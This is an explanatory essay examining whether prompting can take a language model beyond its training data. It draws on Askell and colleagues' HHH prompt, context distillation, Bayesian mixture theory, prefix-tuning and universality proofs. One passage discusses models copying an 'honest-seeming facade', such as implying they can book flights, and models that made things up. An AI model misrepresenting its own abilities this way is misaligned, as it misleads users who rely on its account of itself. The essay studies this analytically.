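# Can prompting take a language model beyond its training data?

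## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People steer it mainly by prompting, which means giving it a question, an instruction or a few worked examples to continue from. Prompting is quick and inexpensive because it doesn't change the model itself, but people dispute how far it can take a model. The model acquired its abilities from text that people had already written, its training data, so one might suspect that prompting cannot lift it above the performance demonstrated in that data. We will call this the ceiling claim.

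In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues published a hedged version of the claim in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They worked at Anthropic, a company that develops language models, and wanted to know how far a prompt alone could make a model behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They make the claim in a five-sentence passage, without arguing for it at length or testing it. The passage's meaning depends heavily on two words, "interpolation" and "exceed".

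### Predicting text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model predicts text very well. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model.

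Predicting text well takes more than knowing which words go together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some version of long multiplication. But training a model to predict text does not favour correct documents over incorrect ones. The training distribution, which is the probability distribution over texts that the training data are sampled from, contains sound and botched proofs, and good and bad advice. The ceiling claim starts from the fact that a perfect base model would produce each kind about as often as people do.

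Developers can fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further to change its weights. In imitation learning, one form of fine-tuning, they collect examples of the behaviour they want and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, another form, the model produces its own outputs, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from automatic tests or from a preference model, a second model that has learned to rate new answers from people's choices between pairs of answers.

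A prompt changes only a model's input, not its weights. When a model picks up a task from material in the prompt, researchers call this in-context learning.

### What a prompt does to a base model

The technical term for prompting is conditioning. Let $C$ be the text the model has been given and $X$ a text that might follow. A base model can estimate $P(X)$, the probability that a new document starts with $X$, and $P(X|C)$, the probability that $X$ comes next after $C$. Prompting with $C$ uses $P(X|C)$, while fine-tuning on $C$ changes $P(X)$.

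Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt gives very high probability to 64, then 65, and so on. When they instead fine-tuned models on the list, the models became very confident at counting but never gave 64 a high probability at the start of a new text. This is the right result, because the list begins with 1, so training on it teaches models that documents begin with 1.

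By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(X|C) = \frac{P(C, X)}{P(C)},$$

and everything on the right-hand side belongs to a distribution that training has already settled. On this view a prompt singles out a slice of the texts that the model could have produced anyway. The slice may be far better than the whole. Marks and colleagues describe the first rudimentary assistants in just these terms: developers conditioned a predictive model so that the most probable continuation was a helpful reply, and the thing underneath went on predicting text. What the formula leaves open is how a model behaves when $C$ resembles nothing in its training data. There the estimate depends on how the model generalises, and probability theory alone does not settle that.

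### The passage of December 2021

Askell and colleagues list what their prompt achieved and say that prompting may take efforts to align models with human values further than they first expected. In the five sentences that follow, they predict that prompting will also have significant limitations.

Their first worry is that a model may learn nothing more from a prompt than to imitate "some interpolation of the training distribution". They infer that such prompts will not lead the model to exceed the performance demonstrated in the training set. They hedge the premise with "One concern" and "may", but they state the inference without a hedge or a reason, introducing it only with "so". It would therefore be a mistake to cite the passage as a finding.

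The paper's next example is an odd fit for the ceiling claim. The goal is for a model to be honest about itself and its actual level of ability, and the concern is that it will copy an "honest-seeming facade" from the training data, as when it implies that it can book a flight. A travel agent who offers to book a flight is telling the truth, but a model with no access to a booking system says something false when it repeats the offer word for word. The problem can hardly be that the people in the data performed too poorly, since the model imitated them perfectly and they were talking about themselves. The example fits the ceiling claim only if "performance" includes honesty about the particular system that is speaking, which no author in the data could have demonstrated.

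The last worry concerns advanced systems, which may go through a mixture of predictive training, supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues doubt that prompt design will carry over to them so easily. Treating prompting as conditioning assumes that a model's outputs are estimates of what text comes next. Reinforcement learning pushes outputs toward high scores, so the assumption needs a new defence. Marks and colleagues propose that later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, among the many that a base model can simulate. The model would then still be roughly a conditioned predictor, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

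### What the experiments showed

In the 2021 study, Askell and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (weights). Each was trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books, with about a tenth of them Python code. The prompt was 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant, totaling 4,600 words. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before any of the tests existed.

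The GitHub user jareddk posted the text publicly as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens by describing an assistant that is "humble-but-knowledgeable", then gives sample conversations about salting pasta water, a physics abstract, nested Python dictionaries and a friend's parenting. In another, the person asks about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996. The assistant recommends a search engine because its memory is "a bit hazy", then gives a mostly detailed answer and asks the person to double-check it. A polite, modest human expert would answer the same way, so the prompt itself demonstrates the style that its authors feared a model would merely copy.

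For the main test the authors wrote about 200 comparison questions, some fifty each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and another fifty for other matters. Each question came with a better and a worse reply. The model did not have to write anything. It earned a point if the better reply $a$ scored higher for the query $q$ on

$$I(a,q) = \log\frac{P(a|q)}{P(a)},$$

which measures how much more probable a reply becomes once the query is there. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt, and the prompt raised both the scores and the rate at which they improved with size.

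Prompting made the models better at preferring the harmless reply, even though the assistant never refuses a dangerous request or resists manipulation in any of the prompt's 14 conversations. The larger models improved most, which Askell and colleagues call "mildly encouraging but unsurprising", since larger models are better at recognising the framing implicit in a prompt. The models went beyond the prompt here, but not necessarily beyond their training data. The web contains many examples of people declining to help with bad ideas, and a prompt that evokes a polite, careful assistant can plausibly elicit similar behaviour without showing a single refusal. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that prompting cannot take a model beyond its training data.

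The honesty scores are weak evidence on this question. They were the highest of any category, which the authors found a bit ironic because the same models made things up when people talked to them. The authors caution in a footnote that whether a reply is honest depends on what the model knows, which the questions didn't take into account. A model that imitated honesty perfectly would have passed.

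A second set of tests measured whether the prompt made the models less capable. On two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, it lowered the scores of the smaller models, presumably by confusing them, and raised those of the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered the scores of models of every size. The prompt improved the two larger models' programming only relative to what the same models did without it, and people had already written far better Python than either produced.

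The prompted models received each programming problem inside a dialogue in which the assistant says it has tested the function and knows it to be correct, although no test had been run. In text written by people, code that follows such a statement is probably better than average, so the statement may account for part of the gain. The experiment does not separate its effect from that of the 14 conversations.

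### Training the prompt into the model

A long prompt takes up room in the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once, and it costs computation every time. Fine-tuning on the prompt would avoid both costs, but as the counting example shows, it does something else. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The quantity to minimise is

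$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the prompt, and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first and equals zero when the two are identical. The texts $X$ come from a large general corpus.

The researchers put the prompt in front of a sample of text, half of it ordinary pre-training data and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over the result and stored its 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities. Then they fine-tuned models of all sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt, grouping all other tokens into a 51st category. On many tests, though not all, the distilled models did about as well as prompted ones. Contractors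 who chatted with both preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

Since a distilled model is trained to match the output of a prompted model, one would expect it to equal that model at best, and to inherit any ceiling that limits the prompt. Later work complicates this. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify two weaknesses in the original method. First, the student trains on text that others wrote, but must later continue its own text, including its mistakes. Second, the divergence, taken in the direction above, penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might produce, so a small student spreads its probability too widely. They instead have the student write answers without the prompt, then compare its probabilities at every token with those of a teacher that sees the prompt. They also reverse the direction of the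 divergence, which penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

One test used competition-style mathematics problems. The added context was a list of lessons that the model, Qwen3-8B, had extracted from earlier attempts without seeing the correct answers. The model solved 75.0% of the problems unaided and 77.6% with the lessons in its prompt. After distillation, it solved 78.5% with the older method and 79.7% with the new one, both without the lessons in the prompt. In a second test, a prompt for medical questions raised a small Llama model's score from 59.4% to 66.4%, and distillation by the older and newer methods raised it to 71.0% and 76.3%. Both methods therefore produced students that beat the prompted model they were copying, though only by small margins in mathematics, even though the loss contains no term for correct answers.

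### Three readings of "interpolation"

In mathematics, to interpolate is to estimate values between known points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, treat every training example as a point in space. A new example counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training examples, and as extrapolation if it falls outside. For dots on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area within a rubber band stretched around them.

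With two dimensions and many dots, most new dots land inside the convex hull of the existing ones. With many dimensions, almost none do. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows large, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ existing points, and outside if there are fewer. At 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. When they kept a random 30 of the 512 dimensions in a trained image network's internal representations, about 1% of the test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, lay within the hull of the training images. They conclude that successful models extrapolate nearly all the time, and that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will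 perform.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the earlier paper had measured in the wrong space. The activity of a network's last hidden layer may have 128 dimensions, but in small image classifiers four or eight were enough to reconstruct it without hurting accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training examples. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to some training example predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Both papers agree that whether a model "interpolates" in the geometric sense depends on the choice of coordinates and is a poor guide to the quality of its output.

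Even if models always interpolated geometrically, that would not put a ceiling on the quality of their output. Suppose a baker takes one loaf out of the oven after 20 minutes and finds it raw, and takes another out after 40 minutes and finds it burnt. Thirty minutes is between the two and makes better bread than either. For this reason, Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, separates an item's location from its quality. Ord also adds a third region, "hyperpolation", to interpolation and extrapolation. An exaggerated parody of Oscar Wilde extrapolates along a direction already present in Wilde's work, whereas hyperpolation moves in a direction along which the known examples do not vary at all. According to Ord, a generative model has an implicit measure of quality, but finding good items far from the familiar ones is hard. Ord thought models in 2024 were poor at this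 and offered as evidence that none seemed to have produced new results in mathematics or science, though that evidence is now out of date.

A second reading fits the wording of 2021 better. Askell and colleagues wrote of interpolating the training *distribution*, and the natural way to go between several distributions is to mix them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the mixture as

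$$\bar f(y|x) = g(1|x)\,f_1(y|x) + g(2|x)\,f_2(y|x) + \cdots + g(k|x)\,f_k(y|x).$$

There are $k$ sources, called experts. $f_i(y|x)$ is the probability that source $i$ would write $y$ after the text $x$, and $g(i|x)$ is the probability that source $i$ is the one writing, given $x$. A prompt changes $x$ and so shifts the weights $g$. For example, text that opens like a physics lecture raises the weight of physicists. This is conditioning again, with the sources made explicit. On this reading, the worry is that a prompt can only reweight the people in the data.

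On the third reading, which concerns only quality, interpolating means producing work, perhaps quite new work, whose quality falls within the range of the training data. The ceiling follows, but only because the premise already assumes it.

(Machine-learning papers also speak of an "interpolation regime", in which a model fits its training data with zero error. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this with the geometric notion, and it has no bearing on the ceiling claim.)

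### Exceeding whom?

The phrase "the performance demonstrated in the training set" is also ambiguous, because a training set can contain many levels of performance. In an invented example, the training data consist of equal numbers of chess games by three players, Ann, Boris and Chen. The table gives the percentage of positions in which each player finds the best move, and the three phases of the game count equally.

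| Player | Openings | Middlegames | Endings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Boris | 40 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Chen | 50 | 50 | 80 | 60 |

A model that imitates the three players faithfully, with no indication of whose game it is continuing, plays each player's moves a third of the time and finds the best move in 53% of positions, which is the average of the data. If the game records include names and the prompt starts with Chen's, the model shifts to Chen's moves and scores 60%. The prompt alone has raised its score above the average, but not above Chen's.

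A model that opened like Ann, played the middlegame like Boris and finished like Chen would score 77%. That is well above the best player in the data, although every move it makes is one that somebody in the data would make. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use this standard. With $R$ for average reward on some test, a model $\hat f$ transcends its sources when

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i),$$

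that is, when it beats the best single one of them. They also prove that a model which reproduces an equal-weight average of its sources can never do so, and the 53% above is an instance.

Even the 77% player may not have outdone every text in the data, because Chen has probably played at least one flawless game. To exceed the data in the strictest sense, a model has to succeed where all the sources fail, for instance by finding the winning move in a type of position that Ann, Boris and Chen always get wrong. Abreu and colleagues treat this as a separate case. In their example, a cryptographer and a lawyer together work out whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal, which neither could do alone.

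If the ceiling means the average of the sources, the claim is false wherever the sources differ in skill and a prompt can pick out the better ones. If it means the best source or the whole of the data, the claim is serious, and it raises two questions that are easy to confuse, whether a model can pass that ceiling and whether the prompt is the cause. If someone wrote a prompt that named Ann for the opening, Boris for the middlegame and Chen for the ending, and the score rose from 53% to 77%, the prompt would have caused the improvement. But a model might also learn in training whose moves to follow in each phase, and reach 77% on an empty prompt. It would then have outplayed everyone it learned from without any help from prompting.

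## Does theory limit what a prompt can do?

In the chess example, a prompt naming Chen made the model play like Chen. The prompt shifted weight from the other two players to Chen but added no chess knowledge. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) build a general theory of prompting on this idea in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They use it to work out which tasks prompting can and cannot bring out in an ideal model.

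### The ideal model as a weighted mixture

In the theory, a task is a source of sequences with its own probabilities, labelled $\tau$ (tau). Training draws a task at random, has the network predict a sequence from it, and then starts again with another task. Nothing in the input names the task, so the network can infer it only from the tokens so far. The best possible prediction under these conditions is

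$$\xi(x|c) = \sum_\tau w_\tau(c)\,P_\tau(x|c).$$

Here $c$ is the text so far and $x$ is the next token. Each task $\tau$ has its own prediction for the next token, $P_\tau(x|c)$, and the overall prediction, $\xi$ (xi), is the weighted average of these. If the tasks vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The weight of a task, $w_\tau(c)$, is the probability that the text so far came from it. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to $P_\tau(c)\,P(\tau)$, the probability of the text under that task times how common the task was in training. This is the mixture of sources from the previous section, except that Bayes' rule now determines the weights.

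A network's expected extra loss, compared with this mixture, equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero only if they agree. So a network with enough capacity, trained to the optimum, predicts like the mixture even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. A prompt is text at the start of $c$. Conditioning on it multiplies each task's weight by the probability that the task would have produced that prompt, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

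Genewein and colleagues derive a guarantee from this. Suppose that the target is a single task, and that training gave this task some weight:

$$P^{\text{Target}}(\tau)=\delta(\tau=\tau^{\text{Target}}) \quad\text{and}\quad P^{\text{Pre}}(\tau^{\text{Target}})>0,$$

where $\delta$ puts all the probability on one task. Then there is a sequence of ordinary tokens, possibly a long one, that shifts practically all the weight to the target. After it, the model predicts as well as a model built for that task alone.

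"As well as" means matching the source, mistakes included. If the target is Chen, the model is guaranteed to match Chen's 60%. This supports a fairly exact version of the ceiling claim, in which a prompt can raise an ideal model from the average of its sources to the level of any one of them.

The guarantee fails in two cases. The first is when the target is a mixture of several tasks. Such a target needs the weights spread across those tasks in fixed proportions, but prompts tend to concentrate them. The second is when the target requires behaviour unlike that of any task in training. Its weight then starts at zero and stays there, because prompts change weights by multiplying them.

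### Working it out with coins

Genewein and colleagues illustrate both the guarantee and the first failure with coins. A task is a coin with a fixed chance of heads, called its bias, and a text is a record of flips. In training, all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal model's predicted chance of heads is then

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. Without a prompt, the model starts with a prediction of 1/2 and needs many flips to get close to 0.2. A prefix of 1 head and 7 tails makes its first prediction 2/10, which is correct, but one more head moves it to 3/11, or about 0.27. A longer prefix makes the prediction more stable. After 19 heads and 79 tails, the model also starts at 0.2, but one more head moves it only to about 0.21.

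Now suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and keeps flipping it. The ideal predictor for this target starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5. One head makes the 0.8 coin four times as likely as the other, so the prediction rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, the 0.8 coin is almost certain, and the prediction levels off at about 0.80.

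| Flips so far | Ideal for the two coins | Model without a prompt | Model after a prefix of 10 heads and 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 12/23 ≈ 0.52 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | 21/32 ≈ 0.66 |

The unprompted model's prediction is nearly right after one head but then overshoots, because some coins in its training had biases well above 0.8. The balanced prefix limits the overshoot but makes the prediction rise far too slowly after the first head. An unbalanced prefix would make the model favour one of the two coins before any flips.

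No other prefix works either. When all biases start out equally likely, the weights have a single peak after any sequence of flips, but this target requires two. A longer prompt only makes the peak narrower, since its variance after $n$ flips is at most $1/(4n)$. There are exceptions, which Genewein and colleagues call rare and somewhat artificial. For example, if training had contained only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both plausible.

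Typical prompts narrow the range of tasks, but an unusual prompt can widen it. Suppose 99% of the coins in training are fair and 1% always land tails. A prompt of seven tails raises the weight of the rare coin from 1% to 56%, so the model is less certain which coin it has than it was before the prompt. This matters for the ceiling claim because excellent work may be very rare in the training data. A prompt can still bring it out if the data contains it and the prompt is much more probable under the source of that work than under the other sources.

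### A target between two sources

Askell and colleagues worried about models that only imitate an interpolation of the training distribution. *Why is prompting hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, includes a literal example with coins. One model trains on two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.7, and the target is a coin with a bias of 0.6.

A prompt of two heads and one tail gives the 0.7 coin a weight of 82%, which makes the first prediction 0.61. This interpolation doesn't last, because it reflects only the model's uncertainty about which of its two coins is producing the flips. The model still treats every flip as coming from one of them, and further flips settle which one. After ten more flips, six of them heads, its prediction is 0.70. Accordingly, Wenliang and colleagues found that the length of the best prompt for this coin changes with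 the number of flips to predict, in no obvious pattern, and that longer prompts are not always better.

Even when the target is one of the two training coins, the best prompt may look wrong. For the 0.7 coin, the best prompt is all heads, rather than the more natural choice of about 70% heads. Five heads make the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin 525 to 1, whereas three heads and two tails make them only 6 to 1. A prompt has to separate the target from the other sources in training, and a typical sample of the target may do this poorly. With real language models, people usually don't know what those other sources were. Wenliang and colleagues also found that trying every possible prompt on a finite set of test sequences often failed to identify the best one. So if a few sensible prompts fail, that is only weak evidence that no prompt would have worked.

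### Prompts that are not text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. A soft prompt skips the tokens and supplies vectors directly. Researchers find these vectors by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network, using examples of the target task while keeping the model's weights fixed. Most of these vectors don't correspond to any word.

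Varying a vector directly gives finer control over a model's output than choosing a token. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they replaced the token with a single vector and varied it, they found 46,812, without searching exhaustively.

To test their theory, Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks on random coins: a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They tried to adapt both networks to a target with prefixes six positions long. They searched all 64 possible text prefixes and optimised three kinds of numerical prefix, including soft prompts. For comparison, they also tuned the networks' weights in several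 ways.

They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that is given the coin's bias. For scale, the ideal model without a prompt has a regret of about 2.1 bits over 50 flips of a coin with bias 0.2. The ideal predictor for the two-coin target never has a regret of more than one bit, which is the information needed to identify which of the two coins is being flipped.

On the single coin of bias 0.2, soft prompts brought both networks to the optimum. Performance stayed good for 200 flips, although tuning used sequences of only 50. None of the text prefixes reached the optimum. This is consistent with the guarantee, because six flips are too few to set the ideal model's first prediction to 0.2. The nearest values they can produce are 1/8 and 2/8.

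No kind of prefix reached the optimum on the two-coin target. Soft prompts improved on the unprompted networks but still fell short, even when lengthened to 25 positions. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the weight matrices. The researchers applied LoRA only to the Transformer.

The Bayesian theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because no coin could have produced them. Their failure on the same target as text is an experimental finding, and another experiment shows that the match is imperfect. Genewein and colleagues tuned soft prompts for an untrained Transformer with random weights. It came close to the ideal predictor both for the two-coin target and for random coins, but its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond 50 flips, the length of the tuning sequences. The same method did almost nothing for an untrained LSTM.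 An untrained network has no mixture of tasks to reweight, so the soft prompt itself must have carried information about the target. In this respect, soft prompts are closer to training than to asking a question, and their successes are weak evidence of what a person can achieve by typing.

### Eliciting a skill and learning one

The coin results concern what a model predicts, but Petrov and colleagues reach a similar limit from how a Transformer computes. Its attention layers combine information from different positions in the text. At each position, the layer scores the available tokens for relevance, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the tokens' contributions according to those shares. Petrov and colleagues study prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer. Such a prefix can do anything a text prompt or a soft prompt can do, so any limit on prefix-tuning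 also applies to both kinds of prompt.

For a prefix of one vector $s_1$, the output of an attention layer at position $i$ becomes

$$t_i^{\text{prefix}} = a_i\,W_V s_1 + (1-a_i)\,t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the output without the prefix, $a_i$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes, and $W_V$ is one of the layer's fixed matrices. The prefix pulls the output towards the same vector $W_V s_1$ at every position. It also scales down the attention on all the other tokens by the same factor, so a token that got twice as much attention as its neighbour still gets twice as much. Fine-tuning can change these proportions in any way.

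Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer network to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached 0%, because the network had learned to attend to the smallest digits first and the prefix could not reverse that. The researchers trained another network on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one, adding two) without indicating which to perform, and it performed each about a quarter of the time. A prefix could make it perform any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

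Their last experiment used a 40-layer network that had learned the same four tasks. After prefix-tuning, it could sort digits in ascending order and add one to each with 93% accuracy, although its training had not included that combination. It reached 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefixes can elicit and combine skills a model already has but cannot add new ones.

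The 93% result already exceeds what the simplest reading of the mixture theory allows. If the four tasks are the components of the mixture, the combined task had zero weight, and no prefix should have produced it. Either the network generalised beyond the mixture, or the real components are smaller than whole tasks, such as separate "sort" and "add one" operations that a prefix can activate together.

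The failures are harder to interpret. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) also proves that soft prompts cannot make some single-layer Transformers memorise certain datasets of just two examples, but large models have many layers. The argument about attention holds exactly only within one layer. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix changes the next layer's input and so can alter its attention, although they show that it has less freedom there than fine-tuning does. In experiments on large language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed the attention patterns considerably and still performed badly, so something else must limit them in those models. Petrov and colleagues also weakened their claim. The first version of their paper said that prompting methods "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns, and a later version says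 that they "may not be able to".

### Limits on text prompts

People mostly prompt with text. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove several results about "hard" prompts, which are prompts made of tokens. They take a fixed Transformer and a list of questions with correct answers, and look for a single prompt that, placed before each question, makes its correct answer probable. The prompt's length may grow no faster than some fixed power of the answers' length.

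Finding the best such prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Even deciding whether a good enough prompt exists for a single question and answer is NP-hard. The proof builds special Transformers whose prompts encode a known NP-hard problem, so it concerns the worst case. It isn't evidence that good prompts don't exist, and finding them may still be practical for ordinary models and tasks.

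Yu and colleagues also prove that for some sets of questions, no Transformer can be adapted by text prompts to every possible set of answers. Attention is divided across the whole text, and the question becomes a smaller part of that text as the prompt gets longer, so the model's outputs for two different questions become more alike. Eventually the model can't answer both correctly if their right answers differ. This obstacle disappears when the answers have a maximum length, and a Transformer designed for those questions can be prompted to produce any answers.

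Very long prompts therefore fail because, once the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives practically the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token.

Short prompts are also limited, because when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. Similarly, there are far fewer prompts of ten tokens than answers of a thousand, so most of the answers can't have a prompt of their own. A short instruction can still shape a long essay, because the theorem is about the probability of each token given all the earlier tokens of the answer. The instruction can determine the opening paragraph, which can then steer the rest.

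Prompts whose length stays proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for particular Transformers. Their theorems also don't establish the length at which these problems start in any actual language model.

### The prompt as a message

A model may also fail because the prompt contains too little information about the task. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats a prompt as a message sent through a channel of limited capacity. The user knows the task, and the model has to infer it from the message.

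Their example is a patient whose pain has some exact severity between 0 and 1, but who reports it on a scale from 1 to 10. Patients at 0.31 and 0.39 both report a 4. If the right treatment depends on the exact severity, no system can do better than to treat both as if they were at 0.35. Neither more training data nor a larger model would help.

The general result concerns $K$ equally likely tasks that differ enough for no single response to suit two of them. The user's expected loss is at least

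$$\alpha\,\delta\left[1-\frac{B+\log 2}{\log K}\right]_+ .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the user's tasks that belong to this group, and $\delta$ is the smallest average loss from treating two of them alike. $B$ is an upper limit on the information about the task that reaches the part of the system that performs it. The plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. Identifying one of 1,024 tasks takes 10 bits. If $B$ is 4 bits, the bracket equals 1 − (4 + 1)/10, so the loss is at least half of $\alpha\delta$.

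The floor disappears when the prompt fully reveals the task. A longer prompt helps only if it adds information about the task and that information survives any rewriting or filtering by the system. Mguni and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't turn language models into universal problem solvers. But their bound applies equally to a human doctor who hears nothing except "4". It depends on the message, not on what the recipient learned from, so it neither supports nor undermines the ceiling claim. It does suggest that a prompted model may perform poorly because the prompt lacks information, which could be supplied by, for example, adding an image or letting the system ask a question back.

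### Transformers that can compute anything

One proof seems to remove all these limits. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single Transformer of fixed size can compute any function that a computer can, given the right text prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, which can be arbitrarily long.

Qiu and colleagues treat the prompt as a program. They define a simple imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, or jump to another instruction depending on the digit at the current place. Any computable function has a program for this machine, and the program can be written with a small set of tokens. The researchers then choose the weights of a Transformer so that it executes whatever program is in its prompt. The Transformer writes out the steps as it goes, and works out the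 state of the tapes from this record when needed. The result depends on these written steps, because a Transformer that must answer immediately can't even tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. The Transformer they construct is almost as efficient as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A calculation that takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine takes at most on the order of $t \log t$ steps here.

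Other proofs concern continuous functions. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a proof that a prefix and a single attention head are enough to approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) constructs an eight-layer Transformer for a similar purpose. Hsu and Lai (2026) point out in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that earlier proofs of this sort rely on particular weights, and that nobody has shown that training would find those weights or come close to them.

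Hsu and Lai prove that even a one-layer Transformer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous ones, given a suitable soft prompt. Each vector in the prompt encodes one point at which the function's value is known. For a new input, attention averages the known values and gives more weight to nearby points, which is a standard method in statistics. As a rough estimate for functions that change at a limited rate, a thousand times as many vectors reduce the error bound about a hundredfold if the inputs vary along one dimension, but only about threefold if they vary along ten.

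In both constructions the skill comes from the prompt, so someone has to write the program or know the values of the function. If the program in the prompt is a strong chess engine, the Transformer of Qiu and colleagues will outplay Ann, Boris and Chen. The prompt will be the cause, but only because whoever wrote the engine has already solved the problem of playing well. The 2021 passage is about a different kind of prompt, one that describes or evokes good behaviour and leaves the model to supply it.

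This also largely explains why the proofs of universality and the proofs of limits can all be true. Qiu and colleagues choose the weights so that prompting will work, whereas Petrov and colleagues start with weights that training has fixed for other purposes. The impossibility theorem of Yu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with universality, because it covers every Transformer, including specially built ones, but it assumes a different setting. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and a form of attention that can pick out one token and ignore all others, however long the text is. Yu and colleagues use the ordinary form, in which every token gets some attention, so a long prompt leaves less for the question. They also require the model to answer without writing any steps first, and they limit the length of the prompt.

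The Bayesian theory also has a version of universality. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that uses the Solomonoff mixture, which gives every computable source of sequences nonzero weight. A prompt can therefore bring the predictor close to any computable target, including the two-coin mixture that the model trained on random coins could not match. However, the prompts may have to be extremely long, and whether short ones would be enough is an open problem.

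### When is a task substantially new?

How far these results apply to a real language model depends first on whether it behaves like an ideal mixture. The theory assumes a network that can represent the mixture and has been trained to the optimum. Genewein and colleagues list limited data, limited capacity, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs as reasons large models may depart from this ideal. In the coin experiments, every text prompt is a sequence that training could have contained, but people give language models prompts that resemble nothing on the web. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers some support for the theory at scale by extending the Bayesian account from toy problems to practical large language models. The theorem about mixtures doesn't cover models that have gone through reinforcement learning.

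It is harder to say which tasks have zero weight. Genewein and colleagues call a task substantially new if it requires behaviour different from that of every predictor in the training mixture. This is easy to check with coins. A coin with a bias of 0.2371 isn't substantially new, even if that exact value never came up in training, because training covered the whole range of biases. But for a model trained on only two coins, a coin with any other bias is substantially new.

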